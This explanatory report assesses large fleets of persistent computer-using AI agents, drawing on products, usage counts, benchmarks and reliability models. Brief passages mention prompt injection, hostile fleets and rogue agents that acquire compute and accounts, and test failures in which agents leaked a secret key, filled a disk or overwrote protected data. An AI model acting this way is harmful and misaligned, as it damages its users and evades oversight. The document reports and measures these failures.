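# Feasibility of large fleets of persistent multimodal AI agents operating computers at scale

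## What is a fleet of persistent computer-using agents, and how large are those that exist?

An AI agent is a language model that repeatedly observes something, chooses an action and sees the result. Many agents are multimodal, meaning they take in images as well as text. An agent that can take in screenshots can operate ordinary software using mouse and keyboard input, which engineers call computer use. A fleet is all the agents that one operator runs on the same model or product, whether or not they work together.

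In late summer 2026, three companies began giving individual customers an agent with its own computer in a data centre. This made it possible to try to count fleets of millions of agents, which until then had mostly been forecast. Counting them is difficult because the companies publish how many people have signed up, and sometimes how many come back, but very little about how much the agents do.

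### One agent and one errand

Suppose a user asks an agent to book a table for four at an Italian restaurant near the office, at about half past seven on Friday. The message goes first to the harness, the software around the language model that feeds it observations, carries out its actions and stores its notes. The harness combines the operator's standing instructions, a list of the available tools, any notes about this user and the request into one text for the model. The model replies with text that specifies an action, in this case opening the browser at a certain booking site.

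The harness opens the page and takes a screenshot. The model receives the screenshot, along with everything that came before it, and replies with a click at the coordinates of the date field. The harness clicks there and takes a new screenshot, which shows an open calendar. The model replies with another click, which sets the date to Friday. The next screenshot shows free tables at 7:15 and 8:45 but none in between. The user did not foresee this, so the model can either accept 7:15 or send a question. It accepts 7:15, enters a name and telephone number, and stops before confirming the booking, because the operator's rules require the user's consent for that step. The user taps yes. The last screenshot shows a confirmation number, which the harness stores. The whole errand might take twenty rounds.

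*The Agent Board* (Hunt, Nguyen and Gill, 2026) describes the same cycle in general terms. In each round, the harness sends the history so far to the model, the model chooses the next operations (known as tool calls), and the harness carries them out and adds the results to the history. According to the paper, agents differ only in their tools, their instructions and the underlying model. Clicking is one tool among several. The agent that OpenAI added to ChatGPT in 2025 had a visual browser, a simpler text browser, a terminal for typed commands and direct connections to apps such as Gmail, according to the technology site The Decoder. Direct connections are usually faster, but a lot of software, such as a small restaurant's booking page, doesn't have one, so the agent has to use the screen.

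Models read and write in tokens, small units of text or image data by which providers also price their use. A model can take only a limited number of tokens into account at once, a limit called its context window. Because the harness resends the history on every round, twenty screenshots fill the window much faster than a conversation does, and a job that lasts weeks will not fit unless the harness drops or condenses what came earlier. The agent's browser also needs a computer that stays on, and phones go to sleep and laptops get shut. Operators therefore run the browser on a virtual machine, a simulated computer in a data centre that only one agent uses. Inference, the running of a trained model to produce output, happens separately on specialised chips that many agents share.

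Suppose every table is taken, and the user asks the agent to watch for a cancellation. This requires a persistent agent, which keeps its memory and duties between conversations and can start work unprompted. The ChatGPT agent of 2025 was not persistent. Isa Fulford, who helped develop it, said in Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI Just Released ChatGPT Agent, Its Most Powerful Agent Yet* that the user initiated every task, and that in future the agent should act without a request.

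An agent can persist for a week without running its model the whole time. Hunt and colleagues contrast an agent that calls the model every time it checks for a change with one that ends its turn, occupies no resources while it waits, and resumes when another program reports a change. An agent's active share is the fraction of time it is using the model rather than waiting. For an agent waiting for a restaurant table to be cancelled, it could be a few seconds per hour.

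### What a fleet can be for

An operator can add an agent by providing another virtual machine and more inference, without training the model again. In principle, the operator can therefore go from one agent to a million by adding hardware. Whether a million agents achieve a million times as much as one depends on what they are used for.

In the simplest fleets, each agent serves a separate user. The users' tasks are independent, so an agent needs no information about the others, and expanding the fleet is mostly a matter of supplying more agents.

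A team is a group of agents within a fleet that work on the same task and share information. For a conference dinner with four hundred guests, one agent might look for venues while another collects dietary requirements and a third tracks the budget. The agents have to divide the work, wait for each other and notice when two of them have done the same thing. Teams are already available commercially. OpenAI's ChatGPT release notes (2026) describe a 16 October update that lets its GPT-6 Pro model assign multiple agents to different parts of a task at the same time.

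Some operators run fleets against other people's interests. Ten thousand copies of the same booking agent, each under an invented name, could take every Friday table in a city and resell them. Fleets used for fraud and break-ins have the same structure. These agents run the same loop as any others, but their operators lack the consent of the websites, and often of the company that made the model. The line between such fleets and honest use is somewhat blurred. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* describes services preparing for a flood of agents sent by ordinary customers to get tickets and reservations. One of them, the restaurant-booking service Resy, has said it will delete the accounts of people who use automated agents. Rogue agents would be a further step, since no person or organisation would operate or control them.

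### Grok Bot, Muse and dots

SpaceXAI, the AI business of Elon Musk's SpaceX, was first. Its *Introducing Grok Bot* (2026), dated 11 August, offered a beta to subscribers of three premium plans, two of them for the coding tool Cursor. Each customer gets several agents, which the company calls Bots, so Grok Bot is a fleet of many small teams. A customer's Bots share one cloud computer, sign in to the customer's own tools, message each other and pass work along. A user can also show a Bot a procedure once and have it repeat it as a routine. SpaceXAI's staff often run several Bots in parallel, with one as a "chief of staff" over the specialists for expenses, recruiting or bug fixes.

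Meta's Muse followed on 8 September, at first only in the United States. It is meant for a much wider public, with a free tier and subscriptions at $20 and $100 a month. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse*, each person's agent has a dedicated virtual machine with its own browser, remembers what the person has told it, keeps working after the app is closed, and contacts them when something changes or when it needs approval. A separate "Sentinel" agent on the same machine checks whatever Muse sends to the internet, so a strict count would give two agents per account.

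On 29 September, OpenAI announced dots, which it describes in *Introducing dots* as "always-on agents". Each has its own cloud computer. Riley (2026), in *OpenAI launches Dots, always-on AI agents in ChatGPT*, adds that a dot can reach more than 4,000 apps through plugins. When a dot has no assignment, it looks for ways to help, and while doing so it can read its owner's apps but not change anything in them. The first rollout covered adults on the Business Premium plan and the Pro plans, which start at $100 a month, but excluded the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK.

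On 2 December, OpenAI opened dots to subscribers on the $20 Plus plan and to the European markets where they had been unavailable (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*). *Dots opens up* (Ortiz, 2026) attributes the European delay to regulatory approvals. OpenAI had started small because dots need a lot of computing power, and it says more efficient models made the expansion possible.

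Forlini mentions a similar product from a startup named Instinct. *OpenAI Takes Dots to ChatGPT Plus Users Worldwide* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Anthropic has also offered a research preview of an agent named Claude Duet since 21 October.

Muse has the best-documented numbers. *Meta's Muse app surpasses 5M downloads and 3M weekly users* (Hutchinson, 2026) reported that the app had passed 5 million downloads by 1 October. Its figure of 3 million weekly users matches internal data in The Information's *Meta's Muse Tops 3 Million Weekly Users*. According to those data, more than 3 million people prompted the agent at least once a week, and more than 4 million used it in some way. Up to about a million people a week were therefore using Muse without asking it for anything. Some presumably read what the agent had brought them unprompted, which is the purpose of persistence, and others may only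 have opened the app.

Three weeks later Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, gave investors a larger figure. More than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up Muse agents, and a quarter of them, about 2.5 million, used the agent daily, according to Osmonbekov (2026), in *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse*. The 10 million figure counts set-ups, despite the word "used" in the title. The Associated Press report, *Meta Q3 revenue tops estimates* (Veiga, 2026), uses the safer wording "set up accounts".

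Outside estimates support this. EconoTimes' *Meta's Muse Reaches Estimated 10.2 Million U.S. Downloads* (2026) reports an estimate from Sensor Tower, a firm that tracks app use, that 30% of new users in the United States were still active a week after they started. Sensor Tower also estimated that Muse accounted for 39% of Meta's advertising spending in the first weeks of October. Promotion on that scale brings in many people who only want to try Muse briefly, so the sign-up total is a poor guide to how many will still have a working agent a year later. Meta does not appear to have published a new total since October.

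The published count for Grok Bot is smaller and stricter, since it includes only people who both pay and use it weekly. SpaceX's president, Gwynne Shotwell, told analysts on 20 October that Grok Bot had reached 800,000 paid weekly users earlier that month, twice the September number (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Grok Bot is growing fast*). Each user may run several Bots, so the number of agents could well be in the millions, though SpaceX has not given a figure.

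There seems to be no public count of dots. At launch each user could have only one, so the number of paying ChatGPT subscribers sets a ceiling. That number is more than 100 million, according to the Chinese financial site East Money (2026), but some subscribers pay for the cheaper Go plan, which does not include dots, and many of the rest will never create one. *Dots are OpenAI's new personal agents* (Bonifacic, 2026) reports that OpenAI plans to let people run more than one dot. After that, the number of users will no longer show even roughly how many agents there are.

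The sizes of business and coding fleets are even harder to estimate. Shotwell named businesses as Grok Bot's fastest-growing category, for work in IT, sales, marketing and engineering, but gave no figure. OpenAI's Codex Cloud gives each coding task an isolated workspace that stays active while the programmer's computer sleeps, so one programmer can have many agents at work. OpenAI has also previewed specialist dots, which Riley describes as pilots. An employer sets them up with their own identity and credentials for a single job, such as processing invoices. Hunt and colleagues give the one concrete size for a single customer, citing press coverage of an account with about a hundred persistent agents.

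Office software may soon produce very large agent counts that mean little, because an administrator's setting can create thousands of agents that no employee has asked for. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* describes dots as enabled by default in ChatGPT Enterprise, the version for large organisations, while Ortiz dates the default to 13 January, after a free trial.

### Accounts, running agents and work

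Three numbers can describe the size of a fleet. The first is the number of accounts, which is what companies announce. The second is the number of agents for which the model is running at a given moment, which determines how many chips the operator needs. The third is human-equivalent work, meaning the hours that competent people would have needed to do the work that the agents finished correctly.

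A calculation with Muse's figures shows how far apart they can lie. Take 10 million accounts, of which a quarter are in use on a given day, and assume that each of those agents runs the model for half an hour in the day. The half hour is a guess for the sake of illustration, since Meta has published nothing of the kind. The average number awake is then

10,000,000 × 0.25 × (0.5 ÷ 24) ≈ 52,000.

That is about one account in two hundred. The true average could be several times higher or lower, and the evening peak will be well above it. Daily use is also an imperfect measure of activity, because a persistent agent can work on days when its owner doesn't check it. Ortiz, for example, set up a dot, gave it no further input, and began to receive notifications about things it had detected.

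Estimating how much work the agents do requires more guesses. If each of the 2.5 million agents in use attempts two errands a day, each of which would take a person ten minutes, and three in four succeed, each user saves fifteen minutes a day. If the user also spends five minutes per errand explaining, approving and checking, the net saving is five minutes. Over 2.5 million people, that is about 208,000 hours a day, or 26,000 eight-hour working days. So 10 million accounts might mean an average of 52,000 agents running at a time and the daily output of 26,000 people.

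That order can change. A coding agent that finishes in an hour what would take an engineer a day does the work of several people while it is active, but a team of agents that repeat each other's mistakes may do less than one person. Small changes in reliability can greatly affect the net saving. Under the same assumptions, a success rate of one in two would reduce it to zero without changing the number of accounts or active agents.

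A fleet that is large by all three measures has to meet several conditions. Each agent must use a computer well enough that its owner can leave it to work on the booking page unsupervised. It must also keep working reliably over long periods. Researchers express part of this ability as a time horizon, the length of task an agent completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long a skilled person needs for the task. A persistent agent must also keep track of its duties for months. Teams must achieve more than one good agent would, which is easiest to establish where a verifier, a program that scores results automatically, can check the outcome. Someone has to supply the computing power and pay for it, and websites, banks and app makers have to allow the agents to use their services.

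In a large fleet, a fault that is a nuisance in one agent must still be tolerable in ten million copies. One such fault is susceptibility to prompt injection, in which an agent mistakes text planted in a web page, message or file for instructions. To run a fleet, hostile groups and rogue agents would have to get computing power, accounts and money without the goodwill of the people who control those resources. Open-weight models, which anyone with the hardware can download and run, remove only the need for a model maker's permission.

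## Can an agent operate a computer as well as a person?

On jobs of a few minutes, the best agents now outscore the people who took the same test. They complete perhaps 30 to 45% of jobs that take a skilled person an hour or two, and get part of the way through most of the rest. Agents mostly fail because they lose track of what the job requires. Speed and clicking in the right place are no longer the main obstacles.

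### The skills involved

Suppose an agent has to copy a hotel charge from a bank's website into an expense form. It must read the screen well enough to tell the room charge from the deposit, and remember the amount after the bank's page has left the screen. It must locate the amount field and click inside it, a skill researchers call grounding. It must also choose the right action, which may depend on knowing that this form needs an account code first. If the form clears a date without warning because the format is wrong, the agent must notice.

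Models learn to read screens largely from the general training on images and text that every multimodal model gets. For grounding, developers add screenshots paired with the coordinates of particular controls. Such pairs are easy to get from web pages, because a page's code lists its buttons and the browser records where it draws them. The ScreenSpot-Pro test measures grounding alone by giving a model a screenshot of professional software and asking it to point to a control that matches a description. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's September 2026 announcement of that model, reports that it scored 92.7%, up from 76.9% for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

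Developers teach models which action to choose by training them to imitate recordings of people using computers. In *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025), XLANG Lab, a research group at the University of Hong Kong, credited such recordings with most of the success of the leading agents of mid-2025. Developers also use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts whole tasks on a virtual machine, a verifier scores the results, and training makes the more successful sequences of actions more likely.

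Noticing failures and carrying information are harder to train separately. Recordings of competent people contain few mistakes, so imitation probably teaches an agent little about recovering from them. Reinforcement learning rewards a recovery only indirectly, when it improves the final result. Researchers mostly test both skills through complete tasks.

Unfamiliar interfaces have become less of a problem. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small games that come without instructions, so a player has to work out the controls and the goal. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* found that Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of the levels. Astra's score depended heavily on the harness, however. It was 62.7% with a standard harness that let the model carry its own notes forward, and 99.9% with one that also preserved its reasoning between requests.

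### OSWorld and its human baseline

The best-known test of whole tasks is OSWorld, which XLANG Lab and its collaborators released in April 2024. It consists of 369 tasks in ordinary desktop programs and websites. For each task, a script prepares a virtual machine with the necessary files and programs. The agent then receives an instruction, such as to double-space the first two paragraphs of a document. When the agent stops, another script checks the final state of the machine, in this case the document. Because the script checks only the result, the agent can use menus, keyboard shortcuts or any other method.

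People completed 72.36% of the tasks in the original study, and the best model completed 12.24%. The main weaknesses of the 2024 models were grounding (locating the right element on the screen) and knowledge of how the programs worked.

Some of the failures were caused by flaws in the test. By mid-2025, users had reported about 300 problems, and a team of around ten people spent two months fixing them, according to XLANG Lab. Shopping sites had started to block the agents as robots. The site speedtest.net had removed an export button that one task relied on. Other tasks had more than one correct answer, but their scoring scripts accepted only one. In the line-spacing task, for example, a person could reasonably double-space the blank line between the two paragraphs or leave it alone. To keep scores roughly comparable, the team changed a task's instructions only when it couldn't fix the problem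 in the scoring script. The team also moved the virtual machines to a common cloud platform and offered to run other developers' agents there under the same conditions.

On this repaired version, OSWorld-Verified, the best system of July 2025 scored 60.76%. A year later, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 reached 86.0%, according to Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard*, which reproduces the official results up to August 2026. Fable 5 is a general model and worked from screenshots alone, with at most 100 steps per task. An agent from Intelligence Indeed, which can also write code, holds the record at 90.2%. R&D World (2026) lists similar figures from the developers themselves, with 85.0% for Fable 5, 83.4% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 78.7% for GPT-5.5.

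Part of the rise comes from allowing agents more steps. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 42.9% with a limit of 15 steps, 58.1% with 50, and 62.9% with 100.

An agent that scores 86% is well above the human baseline of 72%, but the comparison probably overstates the agent's advantage. The baseline comes from the original study, before the repairs, and XLANG Lab was still using it in 2025. A faulty script may have marked some people wrong on tasks they did correctly. The tasks are also short, with a median of about two minutes for a person. Epoch AI, a research institute that reviewed OSWorld, interprets a near-perfect score as the ability to carry out simple, realistic tasks in Linux-based environments. That ability is useful for errands, but it is much narrower than a person's ability to use a computer at work.

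Agents can also be sensitive to details that hardly matter to people. OpenAI's *CUA eval extra information* reports that in the company's January 2025 tests, its agent did slightly better when the dock (the strip of program icons) was on the right side of the screen instead of the left.

Beating the human baseline on a benchmark can be weak evidence that a model operates a computer as well as a person. In April 2026, the Chinese model Kimi K2.6 scored 73.1% on OSWorld-Verified, just above the human figure. It completed 4.6% of the tasks on OSWorld 2.0, which came out two months later.

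### Longer jobs

The 108 tasks in XLANG Lab's *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours. In one task, an expense claim, the agent has to follow the company's guidelines, find receipts in an email account, match them to bank charges, and recover the employee's details from an earlier report. While it works, a new email arrives that changes what it should claim. The agent should also ask the user, played by a second model, about an inconsistency in the evidence.

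XLANG Lab built 31 websites for these tasks, including email, banking and team chat sites, so that changes to real sites couldn't spoil the test again. Two people worked through each task from start to finish to check that it was feasible.

The scoring is finer than in the original OSWorld. Tasks have 27 checkpoints on average, such as the correct account code or a particular attachment, and some checkpoints carry more weight than others. An agent's partial score is the average share of the weighted credit it earns. A task counts as complete only if every checkpoint passes.

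This produces a wide gap between partial scores and completion rates. Claude Opus 4.8, the best model in the June paper, had a partial score of 54.8% but completed only 20.6% of the tasks. The completed tasks account for 20.6 points of the partial score, and the other 34.2 come from the 79.4% of tasks it did not complete, where it averaged about 43% of the credit. An expense claim that is 43% right is of little use, and it may be worse than no claim if the agent has already submitted it.

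Full completion is a hard standard to meet. An agent with an independent 95% chance of passing each of a task's 27 checkpoints would complete only about a quarter of such tasks (0.95²⁷ ≈ 0.25). A careful person might well miss a checkpoint too. Partial scores help compare models, but the completion rate is closer to what an owner needs to know before leaving an agent to work alone.

Newer models do much better, though it is hard to know exactly how much. When the startup Yutori last updated its own *OSWorld 2.0 Leaderboard* in September, the official leaderboard had not changed since 25 June. Results after 25 June come from developers' announcements, many of which Steel.dev has collected, and from *OSWorld 2.0*, a leaderboard run by Snorkel AI, which helped build the benchmark.

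| Model | Partial score | Tasks completed | Reported by | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 54.8% | 20.6% | *OSWorld 2.0* | June release |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 62.7% | 27.3% | Snorkel AI | maximum effort |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 69.6% | 39.3% | Snorkel AI | maximum effort |
| Claude Opus 5, lower entry | 68.3% | 31.4% | Snorkel AI | maximum effort |
| Claude Opus 5, higher entry | 77.7% | 44.3% | Snorkel AI | maximum effort |
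| Claude Fable 5.1 | 77.9% | 41.7% | Steel.dev | Anthropic modified tasks and grading |
| GPT-6 Astra | 72.6% | not given | OpenAI | offline tasks only |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 69.2% | not given | Steel.dev | offline tasks only, best of three runs |

Opus 5 appears twice at the same effort setting, with completion rates 13 points, or 14 tasks, apart. That gap is probably too large to be chance alone. XLANG Lab changed some tasks and the grading in an August release, so the two entries may come from different versions. Google and OpenAI tested their models only on the tasks that work without internet access. Neither collection includes a result for Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra, the strongest public models at the start of December.

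The lower entry for Opus 5 is about 1.5 times the best result in June, and the higher one is more than double it. The completion rate therefore seems to have risen from about 20% to between 30 and 45% within a few months. If progress continues at that pace, judgements about what agents can't do may soon be out of date.

### Screenshots or code

An agent can use code instead of working through the screen. To add up a column in a hundred spreadsheets, it can write a short program that reads all the files, while a person who can't program has to open each one. The program can also read data that a screenshot doesn't show, such as the full value in a cell that displays a rounded number.

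*StateAct* (2026) describes a harness that uses an extreme version of this approach. Its main agent has no mouse or keyboard and works by writing code that reads and changes files and program data. It passes browser work to a second agent, which reads the page's underlying structure instead of a screenshot. A third agent uses screenshots and clicks, but only when the main agent calls it. Before the job ends, a separate check rereads the saved files to confirm that they exist and are in the right place.

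This harness raised Opus 4.8's completion rate on OSWorld 2.0 from 20.6% to 26.9%, and its partial score from 54.8% to 61.6%, at about a ninth of the cost. The gain was largest on tasks where the agent had to work out information missing from the instructions, with completion rising from 14.0% to 30.2%.

The screen was still necessary. The main agent called on the clicking agent in only 28 of the 108 tasks, and in 1.1% of its own steps. But *StateAct* reports that removing the clicking agent lowered the partial score to 45.9%, below what the same model achieved with screenshots alone. An operator can therefore save money on a fleet by keeping agents away from the screen most of the time, but not entirely.

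Working in code also causes its own errors. In one OSWorld 2.0 task, the agent had to add approved purchases to a spreadsheet. GPT-5.5, which did 78% of its work through code and files, edited the workbook's underlying data directly and overwrote a protected row. Claude Opus 4.7, which split its work about equally between code and the screen, left the workbook intact but missed one of the approvals. Switching back and forth between methods worked worst. MiniMax M3 switched the most and scored zero on 45% of the tasks.

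Many programs also provide functions for other software to call, like the app connections that ChatGPT's agents use. The evidence on these functions is older. The *OSWorld-MCP Benchmark Leaderboard* covers agents that have such functions as well as the screen. OpenAI's o3 scored 20.4% there within 15 steps, compared with 9.1% using the screen alone on OSWorld-Verified. Claude 4 Sonnet scored 43.3% within 50 steps, compared with 43.9%. The task sets aren't identical, so only o3's large gain is informative. It suggests that direct functions help most when a model is bad at using the screen.

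Agents that work through the screen can still save time by batching, or sending several actions at once instead of taking a new screenshot after each. For example, an agent can safely type a name, press Tab and type a telephone number without checking the screen in between. In *OSWorld 2.0*, Opus 4.8 needed an average of 103 rounds per task with batching and 190 without it, and completed slightly more tasks with it (20.6% against 18.5%). If an early action fails, the rest of the batch can go to the wrong place, but on these tasks the benefit outweighed that risk.

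Agents were once very slow, but they are probably faster than a person by now, at least when they succeed. In OpenAI's simulation of response times on the offline tasks of OSWorld 2.0, GPT-6 Astra took roughly 40 minutes per task and GPT-5.6 Sol took 75. The median for a skilled person on the full set is about 96 minutes. The comparison is rough because the two sets of tasks are not quite the same.

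### Errands and paid work

OSWorld's tasks don't represent everyday life well, since many involve image editing and document formatting. OpenAI tried to measure help with more ordinary tasks in *LifeVal*, published on 2 November 2026. As 杨 (2026) explains in *OpenAI 发布 LifeVal 基准*, the company started from surveys of how people spend their time, then asked a representative sample of 3,995 people what they would most want a personal assistant to do. The resulting tasks include choosing and applying to a kindergarten after a move, buying groceries within a budget and sorting out government forms.

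The LifeVal benchmark has 169 everyday tasks, and models attempt each one several times. The Korean summary *OpenAI, 사람의 일상 과제를 대신 처리하는 능력을 재기 위한 LifeVal 벤치마크* (2026) reports average scores of 49.3% for GPT-5.2, 80.0% for GPT-5.6 and 80.6% for GPT-6 Astra. Scores on individual tasks included 93.1% for finding a kindergarten and 98.0% for organising volunteers for flood protection.

These results are encouraging for fleets of personal agents, with some reservations. The score is an average of points earned, so 80% doesn't mean that 80% of the errands ended well. OpenAI used the test for a year to decide what to improve, and a company can get better at its own test faster than at the work the test is meant to represent. It has not released the full set of tasks or the scoring code, so nobody else can repeat the measurement or test another company's model. Astra leads GPT-5.6 by only 0.6 points,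 although it is much better at OSWorld 2.0. Perhaps scores on the easier errands are already near the maximum, and the rest require something other than better computer use.

Tests on live websites are more public. Online-Mind2Web, for example, has 300 tasks on 136 real sites, according to Yutori's *Computer-use leaderboards*. But these tests can't easily include sites that require a login, as *MyPCBench* points out, and a personal agent spends much of its time on such sites. *MyPCBench* instead uses 17 imitation web applications, all containing the accounts and history of one fictional person, Michael Scott from the television series *The Office*.

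Another approach is to test agents on users' own tasks. *Computer Agent Arena* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which 1,058 people set tasks for pairs of anonymous agents, watched both attempts and judged them. In 2,201 votes on 12 agents, the best, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Sonnet 4, did the task correctly about 52% of the time. CoAct-1, an agent that mixes code with clicking, led the OSWorld-Verified benchmark in the summer of 2025 with 60.8%. On users' own tasks it scored 41.8% and came fifth in the voting, behind four agents it had beaten by a wide margin on the benchmark. Wang and colleagues found that agents with extra tools often chose the wrong tool or used it badly when the task was unfamiliar. The two top models are now old, and CoAct-1 took part in only 110 votes, so its exact place is uncertain. An operator should still expect some difference between a benchmark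 score and what customers experience.

*GDPval* is probably the broadest test of paid work, with 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations. Experts in each occupation compare finished pieces of work and choose the better one. This measures the quality of a report or a spreadsheet, but not whether an agent can find the right files and enter the result in the company's system.

Agents' Last Exam comes closer to that. MindStudio describes it as a collection of expert-selected tasks from 55 industries, some with strict rules. In a machining task, a single collision of the simulated tool reduces the score to zero. On version 1.1, Snorkel AI lists pass rates of 47.5% for GPT-6.2 Astra, 46.9% for Claude Fable 5.2 and 46.7% for Qwen 4. Only about a third of the public tasks rely mainly on graphical software, so the test measures professional competence more than skill at using a graphical interface.

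Agents score lower on narrower tests. The best pass rates on Snorkel AI's list are 46.0% for legal workflows, 30.5% for insurance underwriting, 25.1% for finance and 21.2% for a mixture of professional tasks. Astra has the top score, 15.8%, on MBABench 2.0, which requires agents to build financial models in spreadsheets from 101 expert-written assignments. Benchmark designers look for tasks that current models fail, so these figures are a poor guide to an average working day. But agents that easily pass the short OSWorld tasks still fail most of the assignments that some professionals consider part of their job.

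### What agents still get wrong

*OSWorld 2.0* gives the most detailed account of recent failures, covering models from the first half of 2026, mainly GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7. The models had the most trouble with information that was missing, scattered or changing. They rarely failed because they couldn't click or write code.

In the purchasing task, a chat message overrides an earlier rule while the agent is reading something else, and a later message changes the budget again. The agents tended to stick to their existing plans. In a visa application that lacked proof of funds, weaker agents submitted the incomplete form instead of asking the user for the document. In the expense claim, one agent read the rules, compared the bank charges and submitted the report, but never checked whether the submitted fields were right.

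Every model tested spent little effort on its own mistakes, with recovery and repair together making up less than 7% of its activity. This fits the suspicion that training on recordings of successful work teaches little about recovery. It also helps explain why *StateAct* benefited from a separate check at the end, although that check catches missing or misplaced files and doesn't catch wrong ideas.

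Agents are also still weak at timing and spatial precision. On one booking page, an advertisement drifts across the screen, and by the time the agent has seen the close button in a screenshot and decided to click it, the button has moved. A person can click the moving button without thinking. In another task, agents had to rebuild a metal bracket from an engineering drawing, but their brackets looked plausible and had the wrong dimensions.

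Because of such problems, a task that is short for a person can be hard for an agent. Among tasks that a skilled person could do in under half an hour, the five analysed models averaged less than 30% of the credit on 44% of the tasks and more than 70% on only 11%.

Some agents also completed work in ways a careful assistant would avoid. One uploaded a project together with a secret access key, and another filled the computer's last free disk space with audio files. There has been clear progress on such mistakes. On OpenAI's internal test of harmful mistakes in computer use, which uses tasks chosen to provoke them, the failure rate fell from 22.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 2.4% for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI also describes Astra as better at taking in new requirements during a task and at asking questions when the answer matters, two of the weaknesses identified in *OSWorld 2.0*. There seems to be no public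 analysis of the newest models' failures as detailed as *OSWorld 2.0*, so it is unclear how many of the weaknesses it found still apply.

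## Can an agent keep working for days or months?

On well-specified software work, the best agents now have about an even chance of completing a task that would take a skilled person a week. The tasks they complete almost every time are far shorter, though two reasonable methods of estimating their length can give results that differ by a factor of twenty.

An agent can also work for months without facing a long task. A personal agent might spend a year booking tables, chasing refunds and watching for cancellations. These errands are mostly unrelated, so if it botches one, the next can still go well. Rebuilding a company's billing system is different, because an early mistake can ruin later work. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, makes the same distinction in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, where it counts a thousand separate one-hour maths problems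 as a one-hour task done a thousand times.

The main difficulty with the billing system is that errors accumulate. For the year of errands, the agent has to remember what it agreed to do, notice when something happens, and cost little while it waits.

### How errors accumulate

If an agent gets each step right with probability p, its errors are independent, and any error ruins the job, it completes an n-step job with probability pⁿ. At 99% per step, the twenty-round restaurant booking succeeds 82% of the time, and a 100-step job succeeds only 37% of the time. At 99.9% per step, the agent completes 90% of 100-step jobs but only 37% of 1,000-step jobs.

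Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford, applied the same idea to time instead of steps. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, assumed that an agent is equally likely to fail in each minute of a task, counted in the minutes a skilled person would need. Its chance of completing a task of length t is then

S(t) = 2^(−t/h),

where h is the agent's 50% time horizon. The horizon works like the half-life of a radioactive atom. The longest task the agent completes with probability q is h × ln q ÷ ln 0.5, which gives 0.32h for 80%, about 0.15h for 90% and about 0.015h for 99%. An agent with a 50% horizon of ten hours could do hour-and-a-half tasks nine times in ten, but would reach 99% only on tasks of about nine minutes. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent with even odds on Monday's work has one chance in four of getting both Monday's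 and Tuesday's right.

The agent completes far more jobs if it can repair its errors. Suppose it still makes a mistake on 1% of steps, but notices and fixes nine mistakes in ten. It then completes about 90% of the 100-step jobs instead of 37%. If it fixes only half of its mistakes, it completes about 61%. Catching more mistakes can therefore help as much as making fewer, at least when the mistake can be undone, as with a wrong spreadsheet cell but not a sent email.

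Agents were once poor at recovering from their own mistakes and have been improving, although the models in the *OSWorld 2.0* study still put little effort into it. METR's original paper on time horizons, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), compared transcripts of failed runs and found that newer models were much more likely to adapt after a mistake, while GPT-4 tended to repeat the failed action. The newer models still struggled in settings without clear feedback, where an agent is least likely to notice a mistake.

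### Is the failure rate constant?

Ord's single-parameter model fitted METR's early 2025 data, which covered 170 tasks, about as well as the two-parameter curve METR used. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 50% horizon of 59 minutes, it predicts an 80% horizon of 19 minutes, compared with METR's estimate of 15.

The people who attempted the same tasks did not fit the model of a constant failure rate. About half of them succeeded at tasks of an hour and a half. At a constant failure rate, fewer than 1% would succeed at 12 hours, but more than 20% did. (Ord gives the prediction as 6.25%, but 12 hours is eight times as long, and eight halvings leave about 0.4%.) People may be better than agents at correcting earlier mistakes. The graph also pools people of different ability, and the more able ones would make up most of the successes on long tasks.

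In February 2026, Ord dropped the assumption of a constant failure rate for agents too. Gus Hamilton had fitted the same data with a Weibull curve, whose extra parameter, k, describes how the failure rate changes. A k of 1 means a constant rate, and a lower k means the rate falls as the task goes on. Ord's *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* reports that k was below 1 for every model, mostly around 0.6, and about 0.37 for people.

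The choice of curve matters a lot for an operator who needs reliability. The table applies both curves to an agent with a 50% horizon of ten hours.

| Failure rate | 80% horizon | 90% horizon | 99% horizon | Success on a 40-hour task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant (k = 1) | 3.2 hours | 1.5 hours | 9 minutes | 6% |
| Falling (k = 0.6) | 1.5 hours | 26 minutes | 31 seconds | 20% |

With a falling failure rate, the agent does better on very long tasks and worse on short ones. METR's curve fits slightly better than Hamilton's and gives a 99% horizon about twenty times as long. Ord concluded that 99% horizons are very uncertain, and that much useful work needs that reliability.

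Any of these curves can also give a false picture of what happens during a task. Suppose half of the tasks suit an agent well and half suit it badly, and its failure rate within each task is constant. Most of its successes on long tasks will come from the half that suits it, so the overall curve will look as if the agent becomes less likely to fail over time, although its failure rate never falls within any task. Ord mentioned this possibility in a footnote in 2025, and Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proved that it is a general obstacle. Curves like Hamilton's are compatible with a failure rate that falls, stays constant or rises within each task.

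METR's data show large differences between tasks. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If each run had had a 50% chance of success, all six runs would have succeeded on fewer than 2% of these tasks.

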